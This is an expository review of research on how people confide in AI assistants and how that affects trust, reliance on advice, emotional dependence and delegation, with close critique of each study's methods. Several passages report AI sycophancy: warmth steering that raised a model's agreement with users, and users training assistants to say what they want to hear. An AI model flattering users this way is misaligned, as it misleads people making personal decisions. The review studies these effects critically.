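People tend to answer one disclosure with another, which is called *reciprocity*. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that people also do this with computers. They were more likely to reveal intimate information when the computer first offered information about itself and when the questions became personal gradually. In a second experiment, an intimate exchange with a computer affected how people behaved as consumers in later interactions, though they might have acted out of obligation rather than trust.

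Kang and Gratch, in *Socially Anxious People Reveal More Personal Information with Virtual Counselors*, tested whether a machine's story about itself affects disclosure and rapport. Forty adults spoke with an animated counsellor that talked about itself before each question. One version described a human past ("I was born and raised in LA") and the other a computer's ("I was designed and built in LA"). With the human story, socially anxious people disclosed more than less anxious people did and felt more rapport (4.56 against 3.21 on an eight-point scale). With the computer story, the two groups did not differ significantly.

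Each of these groups had only about ten people, and a significant difference with one story but not the other does not show that the story mattered. Anxious people tended to disclose more to the counsellor with a human past, but they felt about as much rapport with both counsellors.

Kleinert and colleagues also found that, in personal conversations, people felt closer to partners who disclosed more (a correlation of 0.24). The correlation with their own disclosure was a non-significant 0.12, but the two correlations are too similar to show that the partner's disclosure matters more. The model's fictional students disclosed more than the real students did, and when participants thought both were human, they felt closer to the fictional ones (4.48 against 3.85). This comparison used only six sets of answers from each source, and the two groups of answers may have differed in ways other than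 disclosure.

A machine's stories about itself can change how competent it seems. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) tested a scripted AI counsellor called Cure on 193 Korean students. Cure gave every student the same information, but framed it as plain fact, as something another person had told it, or as a painful experience of its own. Some students saw a photograph of a woman beside Cure's messages, and others saw a faceless device. The students replied by choosing prewritten responses, so they confided little themselves.

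Jang and colleagues measured trust as belief in Cure's counselling ability, a form of cognitive trust. Among students who saw the photograph, it averaged 3.19 out of 7 when Cure stated facts and 4.26 when Cure claimed painful experiences, so the stories raised these students' belief in its ability without giving them better information. With the faceless device, trust averaged 4.12 when Cure stated facts and 3.60 when it claimed painful experiences, a fall that could be due to chance.

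Across both appearances, Cure's disclosures had no significant overall effect on trust. With the photograph, claiming to have suffered raised trust only to about the level that the faceless device reached by stating facts. Many general-purpose assistants show neither a face nor a device, so the experiment cannot show which pattern they would follow.

For a chatbot, talking about itself is also a poor substitute for responding to the user. In Meng and Dai's *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (2021), people discussed something stressful with a chatbot or a human. Emotional support reduced worry more when the partner also talked about themselves. But a chatbot that only talked about itself reduced stress less than one that did not respond to the person's stress at all.

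Jeong and Jung (2025), in *AI with Friends?*, ran a field experiment on a commercial character-chat platform in South Korea. They randomly assigned several thousand users to messages in which an AI character mentioned "my acquaintance", "my friend" or "my close friend". In preliminary results, mentioning such ties increased engagement, mainly because people who replied then interacted more intensely. Mentioning a close friend did not consistently increase engagement more than mentioning a more casual tie, and the depth of the user's earlier relationship with the character made no systematic difference. These results concern engagement rather than trust, but longer conversations give people more chances to confide.

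### Trust in the assistant and trust in the company

Disclosing to a machine can also reduce trust. Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli (2024), in *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust*, ran two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 participants in total. People trusted a brand less when they disclosed information to its AI than to its human staff.

In one experiment, people imagined telling their bank about their savings. Those who imagined telling an AI trusted the bank less, giving it an average score of 5.07, compared with 5.60 among those who imagined telling a person. When people imagined giving their contact details to a new brand, the scores were 4.04 with an AI and 4.54 with a person. Lefkeli and colleagues' explanation is that people assume an AI will share their information with a larger audience, which makes them feel that the company is exploiting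 them. The effect was stronger among people who worried more about privacy, and weaker when the company promised confidentiality or gave its AI human-like features.

The researchers also placed real advertisements on Google for an invented financial adviser. About 2% of people who saw an invitation to share financial information with human staff clicked on it, compared with 0.9% of those invited to share it with an AI. The relative difference is large, but the advertisements received only 31 clicks in total, and a click reflects interest in the offer as well as trust.

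These results do not show that confiding in an AI lowers trust in it, because the main experiments compared an AI with a human rather than disclosure with silence. One of the pilots made both comparisons. It asked 400 people to imagine calling an internet provider and speaking to an AI or a human representative, with or without giving their contact details. Giving the details made no significant difference to how warm or competent either representative seemed. If disclosure alone created trust, those ratings should have risen. However, imagining giving contact details to a call centre is very different from telling an assistant about a failing marriage.

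People may also view an assistant differently from the company that runs it. The woman may believe that the assistant understands her but suspect that its developer will use her secrets for advertising. She might then leave out her husband's name but still follow the advice. Her distrust of the company would keep some of her information private, but it would not protect her from a bad decision. It would protect her savings only if it also made her unwilling to connect the assistant to her bank account.

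### Trust can come before disclosure

Research on privacy usually treats trust as a cause of disclosure rather than a result. In its *privacy calculus*, people weigh benefits against risks, much as Cox describes. Trust makes the risk of misuse seem smaller, so people who already trust a system should tell it more. Lefkeli and colleagues cite several studies in which consumers who trusted a company more were more willing to share information with it.

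For *Decoding User Disclosure Intentions in Generative AI*, Niu, Mazhar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,034 users in China. People who saw an AI as more empathetic or more autonomous trusted it more, and people who trusted it more were more willing to disclose personal information. Their statistical model treated trust as the cause of the intention to disclose.

A survey taken at one time cannot confirm whether trust or willingness to disclose came first. If the two have a correlation of 0.4, people who are one standard deviation higher in trust will be, on average, 0.4 standard deviations higher in willingness to disclose. The reverse is also true, and this would be so whichever came first.

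Intentions may also be a poor guide to what people reveal. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, observed what 222 people disclosed to a chatbot in an online experiment. Trust did not necessarily lead to disclosure, but privacy concerns reduced it, though less when the information was highly sensitive. The trust result weakens the rival explanation that people confide in chatbots because they already trust them.

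Disclosure can also increase without trust, as it did with the chatbot introduced as Sam in the experiment that Dolan describes.

Trust and disclosure might still reinforce each other over time. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes interviews with 18 Replika users whose relationships began superficially and became more emotional as their trust and disclosure increased. The effect of any such feedback depends on how strongly trust and disclosure increase each other. If a rise of one standard deviation in trust increases disclosure by 0.3 standard deviations, and vice versa, the feedback eventually multiplies an initial rise in trust by 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.1. If both effects are 0.7, the initial rise nearly doubles.

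### What users mean by trust

Questionnaires don't show what people mean when they say they trust an assistant with their feelings. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) recruited 24 adults who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. The participants kept diaries for two weeks and gave interviews, and many also shared their AI conversations. None was taking medication for their mental health, so the study provides little evidence about people in serious difficulty.

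The participants' trust combined beliefs and feelings. Seventeen valued a listener that would not judge them or spread their secrets. Eleven trusted the AI more after checking what it told them, for example against a doctor's advice or the sources it cited. Seventeen had learned to shape its replies by adding context or telling it how to respond, which made it feel more familiar and more useful.

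Some users trust an assistant because they have shaped its replies. Clear instructions can improve its advice, but they can also make it repeat what the user wants to hear. One participant, Leigh, liked the assistant because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". If the woman has told her assistant to be encouraging, its encouragement about a separation is little evidence that separating is wise. Half of the participants worried about this kind of sycophancy.

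Many also distinguished the assistant from its developer. One participant, April, felt that the AI could not form opinions about its users, but did not believe the company had pure intentions for storing personal data. Eight participants criticised the companies' ethics or their products' effects on society, and six worried about losing control of their data. They still used AI for emotional support.

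Nearly all of the interviewees described trusting the AI without delegating decisions to it. Twenty-one said that they controlled the conversation, and most of these judged the answers for themselves. One called an AI's view "a really valuable data point" to weigh with everything else. But these are self-reports, and people may be more careful in an interview than they are late at night. After six months, Leigh had begun picking up the phone and starting conversations automatically, without thinking much about the subject.

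The order of events also differed from the causal chain. Nine participants first used AI for other tasks and later began discussing personal matters, sometimes by accident. Eleven said that frequent use and emotional closeness developed after they had gained trust. These participants may have found the assistant useful before they confided in it or felt close to it.

That order may not hold for people in more distress. Volpato and colleagues cite a study of AI support for social anxiety in which people with more severe problems came to trust the AI because it seemed empathetic and non-judgemental. Among people with milder symptoms, its inaccuracies, poor long-term memory and limited understanding of their situation hindered trust.

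## Does emotional conversation make people rely on an assistant's advice?

If confiding in an assistant makes the woman with the failing marriage more likely to act on its advice, her feelings about the assistant begin to affect her life outside the conversation, even though she still makes her own decisions.

Since 2025, several research groups have run randomised trials in which people talk to language models about their own lives and later report what they did with the advice.

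### How often people follow personal advice

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal matter reported following the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

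Surprisingly many people in the control group, about six in ten, reported following the chatbot's advice about their hobbies, so much of the 75.6% has nothing to do with confiding. Discussing a personal matter added about 16 percentage points, with a plausible range of 10 to 22. Some of that increase may reflect the amount of advice people received. GPT-4o made more suggestions relative to the length of the conversation when the subject was personal, and people who received more suggestions were more likely to report following them.

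People also reported their own behaviour, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. "Following advice" could mean anything from taking a walk to leaving a job.

Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people were more careful with higher-stakes advice by having a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommended action was. More than 60% of people followed advice even when the stakes were high, and the rate did not differ significantly between low and high stakes. The researchers see this as a sign that people do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. However, the estimate pointed towards slightly more caution at higher stakes, and very few conversations reached the highest-stakes category.

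Advice has to meet a higher standard when the stakes are high, but the advice in this trial was mostly safe. A second model checked every reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful, and the researchers later judged 0.09% of replies potentially harmful. People who use an assistant at home may not have a second model checking its replies.

The severity of people's problems mattered more. People with moderately severe problems followed advice most often, and those who called their problem very severe followed it least often, at 62%. If distress made people follow advice regardless of its quality, those with very severe problems should have followed it most often. But these participants were not patients, and advice about a severe problem may be harder to carry out.

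### A month of emotional conversation

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied conversations over a much longer period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the study.

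The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to talk about their emotional and personal wellbeing and the rest to debate UK policy. Participants chose from 25 topics within their assigned subject. The researchers separately randomized whether the model had summaries of earlier conversations or started afresh each day.

Kirk and colleagues also randomised how strongly the model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user, using a *steering vector*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. The researchers trained another such list on thousands of examples of warm and reserved replies to the same messages. Adding this list to the model's own numbers at a middle layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes reserved replies more likely. Multiplying the list by 0.5 before adding it halves the strength of the steering.

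The trial steered the model at five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm, with shows of emotion and claims of lived experience), with 0 leaving the model unaltered. Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but users can undo their effect by asking the model to behave differently. In simulated conversations, such requests shifted models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than 0.25 points, even at doses slightly stronger than those in the trial.

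Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about the AI. The reliance score combined their ratings of two statements, one about wishing to talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. After each conversation, participants also rated how helpful the AI was.

| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Emotional compared with political conversation | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI |
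|---|---|---|
| Reliance | +8.61 | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +6.66 | +2.47 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +3.52 | +10.34 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +5.72 | +14.48 |
| Helpfulness | −4.34 | +0.22 (not significant) |

The effects of emotional conversation grew over the month. The gap in reliance between the emotional and political groups widened from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts widened from 4.15 to 9.26.

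### Topic or disclosure?

Kirk and colleagues randomised the topic of conversation, not how much people disclosed. People who talked about their feelings became more comfortable confiding and relied on the AI more, but the two topics differ in ways other than disclosure, so these results support the chain less strongly than they seem to.

One difference is that the emotional conversations give people more to act on. Someone who has discussed sleeping badly can go to bed earlier that night, while someone who has debated a tax policy with an AI arguing in favour of it may have learned a lot but can do little about it before Friday. The debater also has less reason to want another conversation about "problems or decisions". The emotional group could therefore score higher on reliance even if its members had revealed nothing private.

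Combining the two statements makes the result harder to interpret. An average difference of 8.61 points could mean that emotional conversation raised both answers by about that much. It could also mean that the answer about acting on information or advice rose by about 17 points and the answer about wanting to talk to the AI didn't rise.

If the gap arose only because the emotional group had more to act on, most of it should have appeared in the first week, with little change afterward. The gap had reached 72% of its final size by the first Friday, so this may be the main explanation. It explains the later increase of 2.85 points less well. That increase could reflect a growing habit of confiding, or the political group could have found less and less to use in its debates.

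The measure of disclosure has a similar problem, because people rated how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts, not how much they shared. Those who spent a month debating policy had little chance to learn how comfortable they would be. Kirk and colleagues also did not test whether disclosure explained the topic's effect on reliance. A cleaner experiment would have everyone discuss the same kind of personal problem and receive the same amount of advice, and vary only how much they told the assistant about their feelings.

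People can find a policy discussion very helpful for understanding an issue without acting on it, and can act on one suggestion from a conversation they found disappointing overall. The lower helpfulness ratings therefore don't establish that people relied on advice they knew to be worse. The ratings do count against the rival explanation that people relied on the AI more after emotional conversations because it had seemed more useful in them.

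### How much closeness explains

The trial's results allow a rough test of whether closeness leads to reliance. Relationship-seeking AI made people feel much more connected and understood but raised their reliance only a little. Emotional conversation raised reliance more but had less effect on how connected and understood people felt. This suggests that feeling close to the AI is not the main cause of reliance.

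Relationship-seeking raised reliance by 2.71 points and people's feeling of being connected and understood by 10.34 points. If it raised reliance only through that feeling, each point of the feeling added about 0.26 points of reliance. Emotional conversation raised the feeling by 3.52 points, which at that rate would add about 0.9 points of reliance, about a tenth of the 8.61 that Kirk and colleagues observed. The 2.71 estimate is imprecise and only just statistically significant, but doubling it would still account for only about a fifth of the observed increase.

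The same calculation gives more support to disclosure as an explanation. Relationship-seeking raised reliance by about 1.1 points for each point it raised comfort with sharing personal thoughts. At that rate, the emotional group's extra 6.66 points of comfort would add about 7.3 points of reliance, most of the observed effect. People might therefore come to rely on an assistant because they tell it more, without feeling much closer to it. But this calculation divides one small, uncertain effect by another, and having a personal subject to discuss could raise both scores without either affecting the other.

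Making the model more relationship-seeking increased its sycophancy as well as its warmth. In the researchers' tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial's. Some of the extra 2.71 points of reliance may therefore come from the model agreeing with people more often. Luettgau and colleagues found no overall link between sycophancy and following advice, although an exploratory analysis linked flattery to following it more often.

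In Kirk and colleagues' analysis, attachment, which included reliance, peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (about +0.5). It was lower at +1, where the model's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may have put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of +0.28, so ordinary assistants were already closer to the peak than to the cold end of the scale.

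### Five days of relationship advice

Every participant in a Google DeepMind trial discussed an emotional subject with a language model. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 992 people who talked to the model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Their tasks included setting boundaries, thinking about a time when someone had hurt them and planning a difficult conversation.

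After each session, participants rated their closeness to the chatbot, again using pictures of overlapping circles. They also rated, on seven-point scales, how intimate or deep the conversation had been and whether they would act on the chatbot's advice. With each session, closeness rose by 0.15 points, depth by 0.11 and willingness to act on advice by 0.08, or about 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 points between the first and fifth conversations.

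Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model count the statements in which people revealed something about themselves. These increased too, so people did disclose more, as they had felt. Opinions were the most common kind of disclosure, followed by personal experiences. Feelings were much less common, even though the subject was relationships.

Closeness, disclosure and willingness to follow advice therefore rose together, as the chain predicts. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose, which could explain the extra willingness even if closeness had no effect. Akbulut and colleagues make no causal claim about closeness and disclosure, and suggest that future studies test whether a change in one predicts a later change in the other.

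The trial had no comparison group that spent the five days discussing something impersonal, so the rise might have nothing to do with the emotional subject. The tasks also became more practical. The first was to draw up a "blueprint" for a future relationship, and the fifth was to plan a conversation the person needed to have. Advice on how to open that conversation is easier to act on than advice on an ideal friendship, so people might have become more willing to follow the advice even if they felt no differently about the chatbot.

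Kirk and colleagues' participants seem to have changed in the opposite direction, since their sense of being connected and understood fell by 1.7 points a week. The two results are compatible because closeness may build during the first few days and then fade as the novelty wears off. Akbulut and colleagues' whole trial lasted five conversations, and Kirk and colleagues took their first weekly measurement at the fifth. The emotional group's lead in reliance in Kirk and colleagues' study grew while that sense of connection was falling, which is another reason to doubt that closeness increases reliance.

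### What memory and personal information change

An assistant that remembers what people tell it might seem more like a friend and give advice that suits them better. All three trials varied the information available to the model, and the effects were small.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study clearly noticed when the model had a memory, in the form of summaries of earlier conversations. Asked whether it seemed to remember them, they gave average ratings of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory mostly made no difference to the other outcomes, apart from small changes such as a 3-point shift towards seeing the AI as a friend. One reason may be that people can mistake warmth for memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised.

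In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, one group used a chatbot that had summaries of their previous sessions, and another used one that had a profile drawn from a long survey about the person's life, personality and values. A control group's chatbot had neither. Neither the summaries nor the profile made people feel closer to the chatbot. Disclosures increased faster in the group whose chatbot had summaries, mainly because people shared more opinions and personal experiences, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the control group did. People may therefore tell an assistant with memory more without realising it.

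After the first session, both groups with personalised chatbots were less willing than the control group to act on the advice, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey-profile group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people resist a chatbot that appears to know them too soon. That doesn't explain the memory group's result well, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Both personalised chatbots had the same instructions about tailoring their replies, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have caused the difference.

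Luettgau and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. When GPT-4o had people's demographic details and their answers to questions about their mood, wellbeing and chosen subject, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% without this information. The model did not give more advice when it had personal information, so people may have found the advice more suitable. In that case, disclosure would raise reliance by improving the advice, as it does when the woman's assistant learns which day the rent is due. People who used the personalised version also reported slightly better wellbeing at the follow-up than those who used the impersonal one.

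These trials gave models information from a survey or up to four weeks of summaries. Someone who has confided in the same assistant for two years has given it far more information, and Luettgau and colleagues suspect that the effect on following advice could be larger for such users.

### Accepting impossible suggestions

After the fifth session, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether participants would accept bad suggestions by asking them to list up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip. Participants could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant and copy as many as they liked. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal.

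Participants expected ten cents for each valid use and another two dollars if every use on their list was valid. Someone with 19 valid uses and one impossible one would therefore expect $1.90 instead of $4, which was a good reason to check the suggestions. (The researchers paid everyone the full bonus in the end.)

Neither kind of personalisation led to a statistically significant increase in the number of impossible suggestions people accepted. Compared with the control group, people whose chatbot had memory accepted an average of 0.12 more, and people whose chatbot had a survey profile accepted 0.17 more. In an exploratory analysis, the memory group also accepted 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions. Taken at face value, this would be an improvement, because people took more good suggestions without taking noticeably more bad ones. But the researchers did not correct for the number of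 comparisons they made, so the result may not hold up in another sample.

The test counted replacing a compass needle and picking a deadbolt lock as "impossible" uses for a paperclip, but a magnetised steel paperclip works as a compass needle, and people do pick locks with paperclips. Anyone who accepted those suggestions may have been thinking for themselves, so the score is a noisy measure of excessive reliance.

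A larger limitation is that everyone took the test only once, after five days of conversation, so it can show whether personalised chatbots made people less critical than impersonal ones did, but not whether five days of talking about their relationships made them less critical than before. It is also easier for most people to judge for themselves whether a paperclip will slice bread than for the woman to judge whether it is wise to raise the subject of separation this month.

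### Asking people for advice

The woman could compare the assistant's advice with her sister's. If confiding in the assistant makes her less willing to ask her sister, she loses a way of catching its mistakes, even if she trusts it no more than before.

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants before and after the five days how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, and a chatbot. They report that people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people, while the survey group did not show this decline. Relative to their comfort with chatbots, people in the survey group were 0.30 points more comfortable with experts after the five days than the control group was, and 0.25 points more comfortable with friends, although the result for friends was not quite statistically significant.

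After the trial, adjusting for their earlier answers, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot than anyone else. The difference was 0.62 points for friends and 1.26 for acquaintances. These figures compare the chatbot with people, so they do not show how far comfort with people fell. The question also changed. Before the trial it was about chatbots such as ChatGPT, and afterwards it was about the one participants had just used for five days, which probably seemed more familiar.

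No group went without AI advice, so the trial cannot show that the AI caused the decline. Five days of thinking about boundaries, old hurts and difficult conversations might make people warier of one another no matter who led the discussion. It is also unclear why a survey profile would protect people when memory did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot using survey answers seems more like a machine and so replaces human advisers less easily, but they did not test this.

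### Emotional dependence

People can rely on an assistant's advice without needing it emotionally, and some may become attached to an assistant whose advice they ignore. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied this attachment. The 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the chatbot by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation, including personal and open-ended ones.

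*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an early account of the trial, reports evidence against the idea that personal conversation increases emotional dependence. People who had personal conversations were lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but they were less emotionally dependent on the model and reported less problematic use of it. The difference faded among people who used it for longer.

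That result came from an analysis that adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which can distort a randomised comparison because the kind of conversation may affect how long people stay. The researchers also took their starting measure of dependence at the end of the first week, so a before-and-after comparison would miss any dependence that formed before then. In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

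In the study, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, and people who trusted it more were more dependent on it. Neither pattern shows which came first. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, and people who have come to depend on it may convince themselves that it is trustworthy.

Fang and colleagues' result does not contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding on reliance. People in Fang and colleagues' open-ended conversations could also talk about personal matters, so they differed less from the personal group than Kirk and colleagues' policy debaters did from the emotional group. The two trials also measured different outcomes.

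Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of dependence by identifying participants who came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less. They judged wanting by how sad participants were when each week's conversations ended, and classed 23% of participants in this group. They estimated that one more person would join the group for every 23 assigned to emotional instead of political conversation, or for every 11 if the AI was also relationship-seeking. But the classification depended only on whether each person's ratings tended to rise or fall, not on how much they changed. Someone whose sadness rose very slightly while their liking dipped would count, so the 23% is weak evidence of how many people had a problem.

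Emotional conversation also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, it had no significant effect on that inclination a month later. Confiding repeatedly may therefore lead people to confide more, whether or not it makes them follow more advice.

### Whether the advice helps

Relying on an assistant's advice is easier to defend if following it helps people, but Luettgau and colleagues' trial does not establish that it does. Participants who reported following advice felt better two to three weeks later than those who did not. This was also true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better, whatever the suggestions were.

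Comparing the groups as the researchers assigned them avoids that problem. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Talking to GPT-4o about a personal problem therefore improved people's wellbeing no more than talking about hobbies did, although it led more of them to report following its advice.

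A month of daily emotional conversation did not improve emotional health either. Kirk and colleagues' emotional group ended with slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one session suggests that the political group improved while the emotional group stayed the same, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

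General wellbeing is an imprecise measure of how good advice is. The assistant might help the woman have a much better conversation with her husband, but she could still feel miserable three weeks later because her marriage is ending. Neither trial compared the AI's advice with a friend's or a counsellor's, so we can't tell from them whether asking her sister would have helped her more.

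## Does trust lead people to hand over decisions?

By the sixth week, the woman with the failing marriage has stopped asking the assistant what to do and lets it write to her husband and move her savings. Trust may not be the reason, since people can delegate to something they do not trust. They can also trust an adviser for years without letting it decide anything.

### An early experiment with shopping agents

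Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, studied how cognitive and emotional trust affect people's intentions to use *recommendation agents*, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. Their experiment used two commercial agents and measured how far participants intended to use an agent as a decision aid, which leaves the choice to the shopper, or as a delegate.

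The main result concerns *mediation*, where one thing affects another through a third. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of cognitive trust adds 0.6 points of emotional trust, and each point of emotional trust adds 0.5 points to a shopper's intention to use the agent. Each point of cognitive trust then raises intention by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points through emotional trust. If it also adds 0.2 points among shoppers with the same level of emotional trust, the total effect is 0.5 points and the mediation is *partial*; if it adds nothing among them, the mediation is *full*.

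Komiak and Benbasat found that believing an agent was competent made shoppers keener to delegate to it only by making them feel more comfortable with it (full mediation). For agents used as decision aids, comfort explained only part of the effect (partial mediation). In *The impact of internalization and familiarity on trust and adoption*, a doctoral thesis that tested a similar model, Komiak (2003) reports that emotional trust had a larger effect on the intention to delegate than on the intention to use an agent as an aid, while cognitive trust had a smaller effect on the intention to delegate.

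These results suggest that comfort matters most when the woman gives up the decision. But in this model, comfort comes partly from believing the agent is competent, so a shopper who feels secure because the agent has chosen well before may be right to delegate. The worry about over-delegation applies when comfort comes from something else, such as six weeks of sympathetic replies. The experiment involved shopping rather than confiding, and its closest equivalent to feeling understood was the shopper's sense that the agent had grasped her real needs, which raised both kinds of trust.

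"Full" mediation means only that the researchers did not detect a direct effect. A small one may still exist. The thesis describes the mediation as full without making an exception for decision aids, so the contrast between the two uses may not be stable. The researchers also did not assign emotional trust at random. People who already want a program to take over their shopping may be more likely to report that relying on it feels comfortable.

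Participants also stated their intentions without having to act on them, and a poor purchase does far less harm than a poor transfer of savings. Komiak found that familiarity had little total effect and concluded that customers mainly make up their minds during their first session. This conclusion does not fit well with the idea that trust builds over weeks, although a few sessions with a shopping tool are a poor guide to weeks of confiding in an assistant.

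### Warmth and competence in a later experiment

Twenty years later, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, adapted the same trust questions for a language model. They told 407 UK adults about a fictional city planning automatic flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered again.

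The assistant made the same arguments to everyone. For half the participants it used a warm style, opening with a greeting, praising their questions and adding emojis. The researchers separately randomised whether it explained its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

Between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Neither warmth nor personal analogies detectably changed how many people followed the assistant, although the results don't rule out a small effect in either direction. Each feature alone made the assistant about 7 points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

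Competence trust predicted which participants followed the assistant, and emotional trust did not. This seems to contradict the shopping experiment, but Yazan and colleagues measured reliance rather than delegation, since participants made the final choice themselves. Trust in an assistant's competence might matter most when people take its advice, and feeling comfortable with it when they let it decide. Testing this would require one experiment that measured both reliance and delegation.

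The result about trust is also fragile. The two trust scores shared about 60% of their variation, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The result for competence trust was only just statistically significant. The researchers asked about trust after the decision, so people who had just followed the assistant may have rated it as competent to justify their choice.

The warm assistant did not raise emotional trust. The experiment therefore shows that greetings, praise and emojis had little effect, but not what would have happened if people had come to feel secure with the assistant. Participants rated even the neutral version above the midpoint for warmth, so there may have been little room to make it warmer. They also had nothing personal at stake and no feelings to confide.

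People may find an assistant kind without finding it able. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, an experiment with 270 US Reddit users, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured three parts of trustworthiness: ability, integrity and benevolence. Among people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, those who found it more humanlike also rated it higher in benevolence, but not reliably higher in ability or integrity. These are correlations between ratings that people gave at the same time, but they are consistent with Elon University's survey, which suggests that feeling connected to AI and trusting its advice do not always go together.

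Trust might also lead people to delegate by making the possible harm seem smaller. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites research in which people were more willing to trust humanlike agents with decisions such as investing, and other research in which people who trusted more perceived less risk. From these findings, it infers that humanlike design should lower perceived risk. In terms of the delegation threshold, the woman would underestimate what a bad transfer could cost her.

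However, two variables' correlations with a third usually do not determine their correlation with each other. If humanlike design has a correlation of 0.3 with trust, and trust has a correlation of −0.3 with perceived risk, the correlation between humanlike design and perceived risk can lie anywhere from −1 to 0.82. Finding out whether a humanlike agent seems safer therefore requires a direct test.

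### Delegating to avoid a hard choice

People may also hand over a decision because they do not want to be the one who made it. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. None of the participants talked with the AI or knew how it worked.

Participants chose between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out one in ten of the decisions. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to either an AI or a fellow participant, whichever the researchers had randomly assigned them. The researchers told them that they would not learn the outcome if they delegated.

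In the first experiment, 17% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In the second, which used samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the person. Most people in every group kept the decision, but people delegated more often to an unexplained AI than to a human stranger. People also delegated more when they found the choice hard. In the second experiment, 41% of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8% of those who called it very easy.

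People who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided for themselves, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. This gap was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI, partly because people who decided for themselves felt 0.16 points more responsible if they had been offered an AI rather than a person. Those who delegated to an AI felt only about 0.08 points less responsible than those who delegated to a person. Because people chose whether to delegate, those who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate.

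The reasons people gave in the first experiment point more towards perceived competence. About 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person. Wanting to hand over responsibility was a reason for 19% of those who delegated to the AI and 44% of those who delegated to a person. Because more people delegated to the AI, these are nearly equal numbers of people, about 13 and 12. Most of the extra delegation to the AI came from people who thought it would make a better decision.

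They had little basis for thinking so, because the researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, to imitate the participants who decided for themselves. Both delegates therefore reproduced the choices of ordinary participants.

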